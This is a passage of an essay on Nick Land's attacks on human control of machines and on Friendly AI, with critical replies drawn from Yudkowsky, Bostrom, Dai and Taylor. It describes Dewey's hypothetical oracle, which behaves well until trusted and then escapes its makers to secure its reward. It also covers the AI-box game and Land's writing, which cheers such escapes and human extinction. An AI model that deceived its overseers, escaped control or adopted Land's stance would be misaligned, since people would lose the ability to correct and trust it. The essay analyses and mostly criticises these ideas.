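# Nick Land's rejection of human security and of Friendly AI

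## The "human security system" in Land's writing of the 1990s

Nick Land (born 1962) is an English philosopher who writes about capitalism, technology and the prospect of machine intelligence escaping human control. He taught at the University of Warwick from 1987 until he resigned in 1998, and co-founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a collective whose members mixed philosophy with science fiction. He later moved to Shanghai. In the 2010s he wrote the blog Xenosystems, where he promoted a far-right politics hostile to "the Cathedral" (its name for universities and media seen as one progressive establishment) and repeatedly attacked plans to make AI safe. His politics changed a good deal between the two periods, but his view of machines changed much less. He holds that attempts to keep machines subject to human purposes will fail, and that nobody should want such attempts to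 succeed.

Land's later attack is aimed at Friendly AI, a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, for an AI designed to have benevolent goals and to keep them as it improves itself. People now more often speak of alignment, which means making AI systems act on people's intentions or values. Much of the case for this work rests on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). This is the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction and planning, so a superintelligent machine might have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. Such a machine would still have some predictable aims. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation, gaining resources and self-improvement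 help with almost any goal. He called them basic AI drives, tendencies that will appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's similar list includes protecting one's present goals, since an agent that keeps its goals is more likely to achieve them.

Land's essays of the 1990s predate all of this vocabulary. In them he attacked the "human security system", his name for everything that defends human control and human identity against runaway technical and commercial change. Most of the essays are in *Fanged Noumena*, a 2011 collection edited by Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier. They are hard to read because Land mixes philosophy, film plots and computing slang in the same sentence, and the reader has to keep working out whether a line is an argument, a prediction or a reference to a film such as *Blade Runner*.

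### Feedback, and the charge against Wiener

Land's slang rests on a fairly simple technical distinction between negative and positive feedback. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. A thermostat uses negative feedback. It measures how far the room is from the set temperature and acts to reduce the difference. If the room starts 2 degrees too cold and each cycle halves the error, the error falls to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25, and the temperature settles. In positive feedback, each cycle increases the error. If it grows by half each time, the same 2 degrees becomes 3, then 4.5, then 6.75. This happens with sound when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the loudspeaker's output, which is amplified again and again until it becomes a howl.

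The howl of audio feedback stops growing because the amplifier can deliver only so much power. Most familiar runaway processes also end when they exhaust something. Engineers therefore tend to treat positive feedback as a fault, a habit Land finds revealing.

He made the accusation with Sadie Plant, a philosopher and the other founder of the Warwick unit, in an essay called "Cyberpositive". The music critic Simon Reynolds, quoted by the online archive Aphelis, says it was first presented at Pharmakon, a 1992 symposium on drug culture. It was published in 1994, and a Greek journal republished it as *Κυβερνοθετική* in 2021. Plant and Land argue roughly that Wiener defined cybernetics as a science of communication and control, and so as an instrument of human mastery over nature and history. He allowed for positive feedback only as amplification, more of the same quantity on a fixed scale, which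 left no room for a process that changes the thing undergoing it. In their account, he came to the subject from work on guiding weapons and turned it into a general technology of defence against alien invasion. They suggest that the present Human Security System may have grown out of his unconscious sense that anything driven by positive feedback is an enemy of the species. Cybernetics itself then had to be brought under a form of control that was not cybernetic.

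Land's account is weak as intellectual history because it attributes an unconscious intuition to Wiener, a claim that is hard to disprove. The passage from Wiener that Land quotes in "Circuitries" is about responsibility. In it, Wiener says that the founders of cybernetics have started something with "great possibilities for good or evil". Land comments that Wiener was "still a moralist", which is fair, but worrying about misuse is different from fearing positive feedback. To document that fear, Land has to quote a later writer, K. M. Sayre, who wrote in 1976 that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system it occurs in.

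*Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled* (Hayles, 1999), an essay on Wiener and "cybernetic anxiety", independently supports the idea that cybernetics put the human boundary in question. Hayles argues that perhaps the most disturbing implication of early cybernetics was that the boundaries of the human subject are constructed rather than given. She illustrates this with a question the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used to ask graduate students, which was whether a blind man's cane is part of him. On this account, Wiener's science did as much to dissolve the boundary as to guard it. Plant and Land would probably agree, since they picture Wiener trying to contain something he had himself let loose.

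### What the system covers

The phrase "human security system" was in print by 1992, in "Circuitries". It is unclear whether it was already in the version of "Cyberpositive" that Plant and Land read out that year. "Circuitries" first uses it as a name for American hegemony and the industrial corporation. Land is discussing a 1947 text by the French poet and dramatist Antonin Artaud, who described an America bent on replacing nature with manufactured substitutes and ready to fight wars for its factories. Land takes this as a report on the birth of "the New World Order or Human Security System".

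The Greek translator of "Cyberpositive" connects the phrase instead with "human security", a doctrine that the United Nations adopted after the Cold War to justify protecting populations from epidemics, mass displacement and similar crises. The two terms are similar, which may have helped Land's phrase catch on. But the UN report that made the doctrine widely known came out in 1994, two years after "Circuitries", and Land's own discussion points to Artaud.

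By 1993 Land had extended the term to the family and the self. "Machinic Desire" opens with the interview scene from *Blade Runner*, in which an examiner tests a suspected replicant (a manufactured human) for emotional responses and the replicant shoots him. Land forecasts that the replicants will come out of hiding "to overthrow the human security system". He calls the system's units "Politically Organized Defensive Systems", or pods. Authority passes down through them from public institutions to the family and from the family to the self, and each unit lets in the outside world only on its own terms.

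Land bases the smallest unit of the human security system, the individual organism, on Sigmund Freud's work. Freud supposed that the nervous system exists to get rid of stimulation, or to keep it as low as possible. He also noticed that an organism has a shield against stimuli from outside but none against its own drives. Land describes the organism in political terms, as "a little security system, a miniaturized city-state", fairly safe from attack but very vulnerable to insurrection. He makes conscience part of the same system, and in "Circuitries" he gives the superego, Freud's name for the internalised voice of authority, its own "police functions".

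"Meltdown", a talk of May 1994 that the Warwick unit published in 1997, includes machines in the definition most plainly. Land describes politics since the Greeks as police work with the Human Security System at its centre. This work protects what he lists as "self, family, community, nation". Artificial intelligence is property in this world, and its owners keep it chained in "Asimov-ROM". The term combines Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm human beings, with read-only memory, which a computer cannot overwrite. AI also faces the "Turing cops", taken from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, where a police force exists to stop AIs from becoming too intelligent. Land says that an AI in these conditions "has to be cunning from the start".

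This picture of fixed rules that the machine cannot edit, a guard outside, and a prisoner with every reason to deceive the guard is familiar from the later debate. Land took it from science fiction, about seven years before Yudkowsky was writing about Friendly AI. He had no account of how anyone might give a machine goals of its own that were good for people, and the only form of safety in "Meltdown" is restraint.

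The threats to the system are as varied as its defences. Plant and Land name drug traffickers, illegal migrants, money-laundering networks, retroviruses and computer viruses, all of which they see as spreading through channels that the defended body needs for its own traffic. At its broadest, the term covers biology itself. In their introduction to Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011), Mackay and Brassier equate the Human Security System with the "torture chamber of organic specificity", meaning the condition of having one particular kind of body and mind and no other. By this stage it is hard to see what the term excludes, and nearly anything could be taken to confirm a concept that covers the Pentagon, the family, conscience and skin.

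### Forecast, description and allegiance

Land predicts that human control will end, describes how people defend it, and sides with whatever is ending it, often in a single sentence. The prediction, the description and the endorsement need separating because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most sober version of the forecast is in "Circuitries". In 1992 Land conceded that artificial intelligence might need "a few decades" to overtake biological intelligence, but he called it superstition to suppose that human dominance would last for centuries more. "Human brains are to thinking what mediaeval villages were to engineering", he wrote, meaning that they were cramped places where it started. The forecast has aged better than any other prediction in these essays. Land also made a good guess about method in "Meltdown", where he contrasted AI built from explicit rules and databases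 with "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks, which did become the dominant approach. He considered the rule-based kind tame and expected the connectionist kind to be explosive and impossible to predict from theory.

The same talk contains the line "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and a timetable. Land gives a series of thresholds: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. The gaps between them are 256 years, then 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each is half the one before, so that however long the series continues it never gets past a fixed date:

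1500 + 256 + 128 + 64 + … = 1500 + 512 = 2012.

An infinite number of thresholds would fall before the end of that year. Land offers no measurements to support the dates and doesn't explain in the talk why the gaps should halve. He calls the curve "logistic", which is either a pun on logistics or a slip. A logistic curve is ordinarily S-shaped and flattens as growth meets a limit, so it describes a runaway process that negative feedback eventually restrains. The year 2012 passed without the singularity, which shows that the arithmetic had little basis but does not refute the idea that technical change drives further technical change.

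"Machinic Desire" contains the strangest and most quoted form of the forecast. Land writes that what appears to be the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...", which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Read literally, this is backward causation, with a future AI arranging its own construction in the past, and Land gives no reason to believe in that. On a milder reading, investors spend money today because of what they expect to exist tomorrow, and their spending helps to bring it about, so the expected thing works as a cause before it exists. Land gives this reading some support when he says that prices bring in the future "as an abstract magnitude", and when he traces money's drift from metal towards credit. But he plainly wants more than a theory of investment. He says that AI is not going to visit us from a laboratory; we are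 being drawn out to where it already lurks. The milder reading keeps what is plausible in this, but it replaces the future AI with present expectations, which can be wrong, and people have often invested in futures that never arrived.

Land's description of human defences could be right even if all these forecasts failed. States police drugs, borders and software in similar ways, and people tend to treat threats to an institution like infections.

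Land also sides with the process that he predicts will end human control. He dismisses planning as "cybernetics in a swamp" and says that revolution must press towards "ever more uninhibited marketization" of whatever is dissolving society. In "Meltdown" he declares all political institutions, including universities, to be military targets. This allegiance does not follow from the prediction, since someone could accept that human control will end soon and regard it as the worst thing that will ever happen.

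Land offers a reply of sorts in "Machinic Desire". He says it is naive to ask whether we want capitalism, because the market has already shaped our wants and we cannot use them to judge it from outside. He draws here on *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari treat desire as an impersonal productive process that runs through people and institutions. If this is true, it would undercut the mourner's confidence in her own values and the enthusiast's equally. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "must", since the process needs no supporters if nobody can stop it.

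### Do runaway processes win?

Stable systems are common, and many last a long time. The human body uses negative feedback to hold its temperature near 37 degrees for eighty years, and cells have been correcting errors in copying their DNA for billions of years. Most runaway processes are brief, as when a fire runs out of wood or an epidemic runs out of people to infect. Anyone who says that positive feedback will defeat the human security system needs to explain why this case should be different.

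In "Circuitries", Land complains that orthodox cybernetics treats two kinds of runaway process as the same. Short-range runaways grow in an unsustainable burst and then cancel themselves, as when a microphone howls. Long-range runaways keep going because they rebuild themselves as they go, so what persists is always "something redesigned".

This argument counters the claim that positive feedback always destroys itself, but it doesn't show that markets and machines form a long-range process, or that such a process overruns the stable systems around it. One of Land's own examples, the chemist Ilya Prigogine's "dissipative structures", is awkward for his case. These are patterns, such as the cells of circulating liquid in a heated pan, that exist only while energy flows through them. They arise by amplifying small disturbances, but then they commonly settle into a steady form and hold it as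 long as the energy keeps flowing.

"Cyberpositive" gives a more direct answer. Plant and Land claim that every refinement of security technology opens new routes for invaders faster than it closes old ones. If that were generally true, defence would be self-defeating and the objection would fail. As evidence, they cite the CIA's distribution of LSD before anybody else did so, the viruses that fill intelligence-gathering computers, and Skynet, the defence network that turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films. They also claim that mass vaccination weakens immunity and helps to spread immune deficiency. That is false as a general claim, and vaccination is perhaps the clearest example of a defence that closes more routes than it opens. To support their argument, Plant and Land would need to compare how fast routes open and close, but they offer only anecdotes.

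Iain Hamilton Grant gave a better reason for the same conclusion in a 1996 conference paper, which Mackay and Avanessian include in their anthology *#ACCELERATE#*. Grant argues that self-regulating systems such as political communities need ever more policing as technology advances, and that the police have to keep upgrading with the technology they police. His example is again *Blade Runner*, where the hunter of replicants turns out to be one. The argument does not depend on the film, since a defender who must use a dangerous technology to control it will speed its development. This explains why the conflict would escalate, but not which side would gain the advantage, because the defenders get the upgrades too.

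"Machinic Desire" contains what may be the best reply to this objection, although Land never presents it as one. He says that positive feedback uses reproduction as a component of its own departure from sameness. Evolution works this way. Each organism keeps itself stable and copies itself accurately, but over long periods the copying carries forward a process that leaves every particular kind of organism behind. On this view, the objection is correct about bodies but has no bearing on history, because organisms can regulate themselves perfectly while the process they belong to runs away.

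Land supports it with a hypothesis about the origin of life. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to copy themselves on Earth were clay crystals, and that variation and selection among them produced the parts of DNA, which then took over the copying and replaced the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the idea in 1988, arguing that human beings are now in the position of the clay and that machines will take over from them as carriers of information between generations. The clay hypothesis is speculative, but it is a coherent model of how a stable system could assemble its own replacement without any failure of its defences.

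The clay example also supports much less than Land wants it to. Life, which took over from the clay in this example, is the most elaborate collection of negative feedback known, so the successor has a security system of its own. The takeover, if it happened, is not evidence about when another would occur. Clay is also still plentiful, and on Cairns-Smith's account it lost only its role in heredity, which falls far short of Land's claim that nothing human will make it out of the near future.

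## Friendly AI as containment: the caged oracle

In his blog post "Pythia Unbound", Land replies to a warning in an essay about Nick Bostrom and his colleagues, who study how humanity might die out. The journalist Ross Andersen published the essay in the magazine Aeon in February 2013. *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* (2013), a post on Jason Kottke's blog, reproduces the passage Land took up. Andersen writes that no rational society would hand its government to an AI, and that few would build one that granted wishes, but that somebody might think it safe to build a machine that only answered questions. Bostrom calls such a machine an oracle, after the Pythia, the priestess of Apollo at Delphi.

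Daniel Dewey, one of the colleagues, described to Andersen an oracle whose makers press a button whenever it answers well, and whose goal is to collect as many presses as it can over the whole future. It would behave perfectly until people relied on it, then use their trust to escape their control and secure the button permanently, treating humanity as one more threat to the button.

Dewey meant this as a reason for care, but Land cheers the oracle on. He jokingly urges it to forget the button, raise its own intelligence and turn the solar system into computing machinery, since Earth has been in stupid hands for long enough, and congratulates the researchers on how clearly they have put the case for human extinction. He argues that a machine able to outwit everyone alive and plan for the eventual expansion of the Sun has a mind superior to its keepers', and that only their fear counts against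 releasing it in the story.

Land celebrates the escape of a different oracle from the one Dewey describes. Dewey's machine escapes because its goal is to get button presses, and it ends up guarding a button forever, which is a miserable use of a great mind even by Land's standards. The escape would be worth celebrating only if the machine dropped its goal in the process. Nothing in Dewey's story suggests that it would, and Bostrom expects capable agents to protect their goals. Land's reversal therefore depends on his separate argument that fixed goals lose out.

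### Why Land calls Friendly AI reactionary

"Reactionary" is a strange insult from Land, who was promoting a movement called neoreaction at the time. It was an uneasy coalition of religious conservatives, ethnic nationalists and "techno-commercialists", who wanted to remove restraints on markets and machines. Land belonged to this last group, and in the post "Rift Markers" he told its members, "you're not reactionaries, not even a little bit". He objected to the other groups' wish to make a process serve purposes that people had before it began.

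Land also criticized Michael Anissimov, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute before becoming a neoreactionary. Anissimov argued that the economy should be subordinated to something beyond itself. Land replied in "Monkey Business" that modernity works the other way round. In his account, people build tools for some purpose, the tools come to dominate social life, and accumulating means becomes an end in itself. In "Against Orthogonality" he also attacked Anissimov for treating intelligence as an instrument for "values that originate externally".

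Friendly AI looks reactionary to Land for the same reason. It makes a greater intelligence serve the values of one species at one moment in its history. This objection has some merit. If scholars in the year 1300 had been able to build a powerful mind and lock its values, it might still be enforcing serfdom and burning heretics. Anyone who wants to lock in the values of the 2010s has to explain why that would be better than locking in those of 1300.

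But *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the founding text of Friendly AI, describes an AI that could correct its programmers' values rather than lock them in. Yudkowsky imagines a planet whose two political parties disagree about which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and use it, whatever its programmers believed. If a later researcher wrote a better book called *Creating Friendlier AI*, with a completely different philosophy, a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself to follow that philosophy, and so do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

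Yudkowsky himself labels this a description of perfection. He sets aside the possibility that a mind so open to philosophical argument might also be easier to argue out of its morality. He also requires the AI to keep matching ordinary intuitions about friendliness, "such as not killing off humans". So Land is right that there is a limit on moral revision, but it is much less restrictive than his charge implies. A person can reject most present-day moral opinions and still want to keep the one against killing off humans.

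### The Cathedral and "Anthropol"

In these years Land also found new names for the human security system. In a 2013 post, quoted in a profile of him in the magazine Compact, he asks readers to conceive "what is needed to prevent acceleration into a techno-commercial Singularity" and says the Cathedral will be that. According to the profile, Land had wanted since the 1990s to free runaway capitalism from whatever was holding it back, and by the 2010s he blamed this restraint almost entirely on the progressive left.

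Land's sentence defines the Cathedral by what it does, so anything that slowed the machines down enough would qualify. As a claim about actual universities and media, it fits the evidence poorly. Land thought the companies running the web had become thoroughly progressive by then, yet several of them were funding the neural network research that led to present AI. Friendly AI doesn't fit the claim either. Yudkowsky published his book through a small non-profit outside the universities. The book's policy chapter labels both regulation and relinquishment (giving the technology up) as harmful, and recommends selective support. He wanted a singularity and was trying to make it go well.

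The human security system in Land's 1990s writing worked by negative feedback, correcting deviations like a thermostat. But in "Cathedral Notes #1" Land says that the Cathedral's characteristic fault is its "inability to learn". When things go wrong, it manages what people hear about them and leaves the problem alone. An institution that doesn't respond to its errors can't regulate anything by negative feedback, so it is hard to see how it could hold back the most powerful process in history.

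Land makes a better connection between AI safety and politics in a short conference talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He describes people who had moved from trying to build AI to assuming it would arrive, and who now asked whether "various structures of security" could protect the public from it. He compares this with arguments about the economy. Defenders of free markets say that order arises without a planner, and complex systems researchers had found something similar in randomly wired circuits and groups of very simple robots. Land holds that capitalism and AI are fundamentally one process. If so, the safety researcher is like a central planner, trying to direct a process that works because nobody directs it.

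Planners often fail because they know too little, and a designer of minds could fail for the same reason. But markets depend on enforced laws about property and fraud, so they are a poor example of order without control. A process can also organise itself well without being good for the people in it, just as a parasite can thrive at its host's expense.

Land later built a lecture course on the security theme, "Anthropol: The Future of Human Insecurity". According to bbnotes' *Book Summaries*, an unofficial, machine-generated digest, the course took place in 2015 at the New Centre, an online school. The date is plausible because the digest has Land discussing the scandal over fake profiles on the dating site Ashley Madison, which broke that summer, and a Synthetic Zero blog post, *Nick Land on The Future of Human Insecurity* (2016), shows that the theme was circulating a year later. The digest's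 wording is not Land's, and its details may contain errors introduced by the software.

Land describes Anthropol, an imaginary global security agency that deals with AI, and works out how it would have to think. The agency could not wait for proof, because once a superintelligence had revealed itself, stopping it would be impossible. Nor could it trust good behaviour, since a machine clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to look harmless. The agency would therefore have to act earlier and earlier, on less and less evidence.

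Dewey's oracle is this kind of machine, and safety researchers worry about telling a well-meaning AI from one that is biding its time. But an agency that reasoned only in this way could never clear anything, because every sign of innocence would also be a sign of cunning. Researchers could in principle escape this problem by examining the machine's internal workings and running copies of it repeatedly under different conditions, options that spies lack.

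The "insecurity" in the title seems to refer partly to that of the human mind. Land apparently spent a session on Yudkowsky's AI-box game, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, through typed conversation alone, to let it out. According to bbnotes, the AI player won every public game, but this is wrong, as Yudkowsky later reported losing two out of five. Land concludes that the guard is the weak part of the cage. Even so, a guard whom a human can sometimes persuade is not much protection against something cleverer.

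### Cages and goals

Yudkowsky would agree about the guard, which is why Friendly AI is a different project from confinement. Friendly AI is concerned with an AI's goals, whereas confinement limits what the AI can do, whatever its goals are. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky considers it cautious to assume that nobody will be able to constrain an advanced AI by force. He also rules out any solution that relies on the machine staying stupid or believing something false. On this view, the oracle's cage fails because its makers gave the oracle a terrible goal and then relied on the cage to make up for it. Land's post takes the image of an enemy in a cage from a researcher who was explaining what is wrong with caging.

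Yudkowsky calls the cage-builder's outlook the "adversarial attitude". People with this attitude picture the AI as a servant who may rebel, and pile up safeguards that would only come into play long after things had gone wrong. As he puts it, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He says programmers who find themselves thinking about "controlling" the AI should lose their licence. His alternative starts from the way people treat their own wishes. Someone who decides to cross the street does not pave it over, or spend a lifetime crossing it, because the words allowed this. People don't maliciously misread a wish that is their own, and Yudkowsky wants the AI's kind wishes to be its own in the same way.

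Yudkowsky also thinks that people who expect an AI to rebel misunderstand where rebellion comes from. Our ancestors competed for rank in tribes, so they evolved to resent low rank and to want to be chief. A machine with no such history might exterminate humanity, but it would not make speeches about how humans have had their time and are now as obsolete as the dinosaurs. Land makes that speech for the machine in "Pythia Unbound". Yudkowsky's argument is weaker now than it was in 2001, because present AIs learn from human writing, which is full of resentment and revolt.

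The best reply open to Land is that choosing a mind's goals confines it more deeply than any cage. Unlike a prisoner who knows the door is locked, a mind that wants whatever its makers designed it to want cannot wish to leave. Yudkowsky says that a good safety feature is one "that the AI would self-regenerate if deleted", which resembles a prisoner rebuilding the wall each time it falls down. Land could draw on his own work from the 1990s, which described conscience as a police force inside the organism. On that view, the makers of a Friendly AI build such a police force into the machine.

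Yudkowsky presents Friendly AI as liberation. He ends with a scene from Terry Pratchett's novel *Feet of Clay*, in which a golem, a clay servant ruled by the written words in its head, learns that it owns itself. The words explode, and "Thou Shalt Not" gives way to "I Will Not". Land could reply that it is very convenient for the former masters if the freed servant wants just what they hoped it would.

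The answer to Land is that every mind gets its first goals from somewhere. People get theirs from evolution and from whoever brought them up, and nobody asked for their consent. A prison frustrates wishes the prisoner already had, but before an AI has any goals there is nobody to frustrate. A machine without goals would not try to escape, think or do anything else. In "More thought" Land writes that intelligence "has to be a value for itself". But valuing intelligence is also a goal, and a machine would have to get it from its programmers, its training or the pressure of competition. If goals from outside make a mind a servant, an AI that competition had shaped to seek more intelligence would be a servant of competition.

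This doesn't fully answer the worry. All children get their first wants from other people, but parents who raised a child to love unpaid housework would still be doing something wrong, because they would be shaping the child for their own benefit and denying it the chance to reconsider. So it matters what the goals are and whether the mind can revise them. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, replying to Land in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), similarly distinguishes total control from constraints that keep a process open to correction. By this standard, Yudkowsky's ideal AI is acceptable because it can rewrite its makers' philosophy, but an AI built purely to obey would not be.

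### Present practice

Companies now build AIs that are partly confined and partly taught to care about the right things. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024, and has revised it several times since. The 2024 and 2025 versions were built around a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of developers building on its models, then those of users. Within these boundaries, a model was supposed to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter. The document also explained the reasons for many of its rules.

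Land would recognise much of this. The boundaries descend from the fixed rules he mocked in "Meltdown". A chain of command also fits his charge of servitude better than anything in *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky hoped for a will that would make the right decisions without taking orders. The charge of fixing values at one moment fits less well, because OpenAI keeps revising the document, and a model that follows people's instructions will do different things as people come to want different things. A single company sets the boundaries, which raises a more ordinary political question that talk of the human species tends to hide.

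The part about the spirit of an instruction is closer to Yudkowsky. Nobody can write an instruction for every case, so a useful model needs something like aims of its own for the cases that instructions don't cover. OpenAI can write down the aims it would like, but that does not put them into the model. Land makes this point in his interview with Compact, where he says, "You train it, rather than being able to program it", and that no one knows what is going on inside. If he is right, developers cannot be sure which goals their training has produced, so they cannot yet build the perfect inner prison that Land's best reply describes. They also have a reason to keep some outer confinement while they try to find out. Yudkowsky allowed for this in 2001. He expected a Friendly AI to help build safeguards against its own possible faults, since even a stray burst of radiation could flip a bit and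 turn it into something it would not want to be.

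## Gandhi's pill and the race: why Land thinks Friendly AI must fail

Writers on AI safety often use a story about Gandhi to explain why a Friendly AI would preserve its friendliness. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows he would then kill people, which he now opposes. In the same way, an AI that cared about people should refuse any change that would stop it caring, however much it improved itself in other ways.

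Land thinks the story leaves out the difficult case. In his post "Will-to-Think" he points out that Gandhi knows exactly what the murder pill would do to him. An AI raising its own intelligence would not know what the change would do to it, because its cleverer successor would have thoughts it could not follow. Land offers Gandhi a different pill, which would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values, perhaps radically, in ways nobody could know without taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think.

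### The argument from the pill

Land's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Gandhi cannot judge beforehand what greater intelligence would do to his values.
2. He can either take the pill, trusting intelligence to guide him, or refuse it, trusting his present values more than intelligence. He has no third option.
3. Anyone who defends refusing has to give reasons, and so already relies on thought to settle the matter.
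4. Refusing is therefore self-contradictory, and only taking the pill is consistent.

Land calls this "a Boolean dilemma", meaning one with exactly two answers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and ethics, objected to the word "Boolean" on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Dai said that Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first try to solve metaethics (the question of what values are and whether any are true) to better understand what he was trying to preserve. Or he could study which methods of thinking tend to reach correct philosophical conclusions before applying any of them to his own values. Dai found it telling that none of this had occurred to Land.

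A defender of Land replied that the thought experiment stipulates an unforeseeable change, so Gandhi must either go ahead or hold back. Gandhi does face that choice in the story, but AI developers can make a system a little more capable, examine it, and then decide whether to continue. Their examination may be poor, and rivals may not give them time for it, but these practical difficulties don't establish the impossibility that Land's argument requires.

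His charge of contradiction is even weaker, because it treats two uses of reasoning as one. Everyone uses reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but letting it decide what to want is a further step. Land himself traces the orthogonality thesis to the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions, and Stuart Armstrong makes the same comparison in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*. A follower of Hume could reason about the pill without contradicting herself, because she would be using reason to find out which choice serves her values, not claiming that reason could supply them.

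Someone who disagrees with Hume and thinks that reason can discover what is right still need not take the pill. Trusting reason doesn't mean trusting every reasoner cleverer than oneself. A fraudster may be much more intelligent than the widow whose savings he manages, but that is no reason for her to leave the money with him. Land holds that a superior mind would solve any problem better than we could. This is plausible if the mind is working on our problem, but Friendly AI researchers worry that it might not be.

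Land tries to block replies of this kind by saying that people who rank some value above thought have appealed to a different authority altogether, so there is no point in asking them why. But Dai gave reasons, fairly ordinary ones about risk and ignorance. Negarestani opens his polemic in Triple Ampersand by complaining about positions made immune to reasons. He is talking about Land's thought as a whole, but the complaint fits this step well, since Land has decided in advance that nobody could have a reason to disagree with him.

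### Does thinking change values anyway?

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, started the discussion with *Book review* (jessicata, 2024), a long review of Land's blog posts. In that discussion, Taylor gave Dai a more interesting answer than Land's. Taylor agreed that Land was overconfident and that the pill was unrealistic. But thinking can make people smarter, and Taylor expected that anyone who thought hard about metaethics would in practice end up with different values. If so, thinking would gradually have the same effects on Dai's cautious Gandhi as the pill.

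Dai doubted that this had to happen. Some people think about metaethics, conclude there are no moral facts, and decide to keep their existing values. Dai considered them overconfident too, but their example shows that nobody yet knows whether correct thinking about ethics must change a person's values.

Another commenter defended Land by comparing a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human being. The commenter argued that curiosity and the desire for more complexity increase with intelligence, and that humans actively want to become more intelligent. They added that we should be glad our early ancestors did not hold back to protect their values. The comparison is weak evidence, since all of its examples except the thermostat evolved, and they became curious because curiosity helped them survive and breed. A mind engineered some other way might combine intelligence with different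 desires. We would naturally be glad our ancestors changed, since we judge the change by the values it gave us.

Taylor concluded that Land's and Bostrom's models are both wrong. In Bostrom's, intelligence and goals are at right angles, meaning they are independent of each other. In Land's, which Taylor called diagonal, more intelligence moves an agent towards one particular goal, intelligence itself. Taylor's alternative, the "obliqueness thesis", is that intelligent agents tend to have different goals from stupid ones, but their intelligence does not fully determine those goals.

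Part of Taylor's case comes from decision theory, which explains a choice by combining how likely an agent thinks each outcome is with how much the agent cares about it. A man who never carries an umbrella may think rain unlikely, or he may not mind getting wet, and his behaviour alone won't show which. Beliefs depend on intelligence, because learning and thinking tend to bring different agents' beliefs closer together. If nobody can cleanly separate beliefs from values, it is hard to insist that intelligence affects only beliefs. But some questions can't be tested or proved either way, and two extremely intelligent agents could bet differently on them for ever, so a range of possible minds would remain even after a great deal of thought.

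Another problem is that a goal may refer to something that doesn't exist. Suppose a missionary wants above all to save souls, then comes to believe there are none. She could try to save the nearest thing in her new picture of the world, perhaps people's characters. Or she could conclude that no purpose is better than another and do whatever works. A commenter who liked Taylor's thesis associated the first response with the view that intelligence is only a tool, and the second with Land. The commenter thought both responses avoid the real task, which is to choose what to become.

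One reader asked whether it would matter that an AI started out friendly if thinking would overturn its values anyway. Taylor replied that a Friendly AI would be a mind whose values had settled after long reflection but were still close to human values, or extended from them. Such a mind would want very different things than people do today. That is a concession to Land, but Yudkowsky had already made it when he described an AI that could rewrite its makers' philosophy. If reflection doesn't fully determine a mind's values, its starting values can still influence the ones it ends up with.

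### The argument from competition

Land has a second argument, which does not depend on what a rational Gandhi would do. He asks who would win if minds that held themselves back met minds that did not. The fullest statement is in "Against Orthogonality", and its steps are approximately these:

1. The basic AI drives are the only real purposes there are.
2. The most powerful of these drives is the drive to become more intelligent.
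3. An intelligence that improves itself for its own sake will outcompete one that serves any other goal.
4. A Friendly AI serves another goal, so it will lose.

Malcolm Pollack, a blogger who sympathises with neoreaction, quotes Land's original wording of the opening claim, which says that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that nature has only ever produced a final value through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", that is, by overgrowing something that began as a means. In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Pollack finds the part about nature plausible if nothing exists beyond nature. Love, loyalty and justice would then be adaptations that helped our ancestors spread their genes. Unlike Land, he concludes that if the universe has no purposes of its own, he is free to choose his, and he sides with humans, the monkeys of his title, against the machines.

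Land's remark about hypertrophy also counts against his own view. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents pass on their genes, yet adoptive parents love children who carry none of them. A means has become an end that no longer serves its original purpose. If nature makes final goals in this way, then final goals other than the basic drives exist, and explaining where they came from doesn't change that.

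Critics on LessWrong mostly objected more directly that the basic drives are means to other goals, so their existence cannot show that they displace the goals they serve. One critic asked what would lead an AI to drop its final goal, since it would have to make that decision using the goals it already had. The critic added that if designers could instead build an AI to value self-improvement for its own sake, they could presumably build one to value human welfare too.

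A user who had posted a compendium of Land's posts replied that the posts made the argument clearly enough for a charitable reader, but the user did not explain where the decision would come from. Another commenter granted for the sake of argument that an agent's only final goal might be to preserve itself. But if the self it wanted to preserve included a commitment to making a particular thing happen, the commenter argued, it would behave just like an agent with that thing as its final goal.

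So Land cannot derive his conclusion from the nature of intelligence alone. He also needs the competition to eliminate agents that keep other goals.

### A race between two systems

An invented example shows how the competition could work. Systems A and B start at the same size, and each can earn 10% per period on whatever it invests. A reinvests everything. B spends a fifth of its gains on people and so grows by only 8%. After t periods, A's share of the total is

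1.10^t / (1.10^t + 1.08^t).

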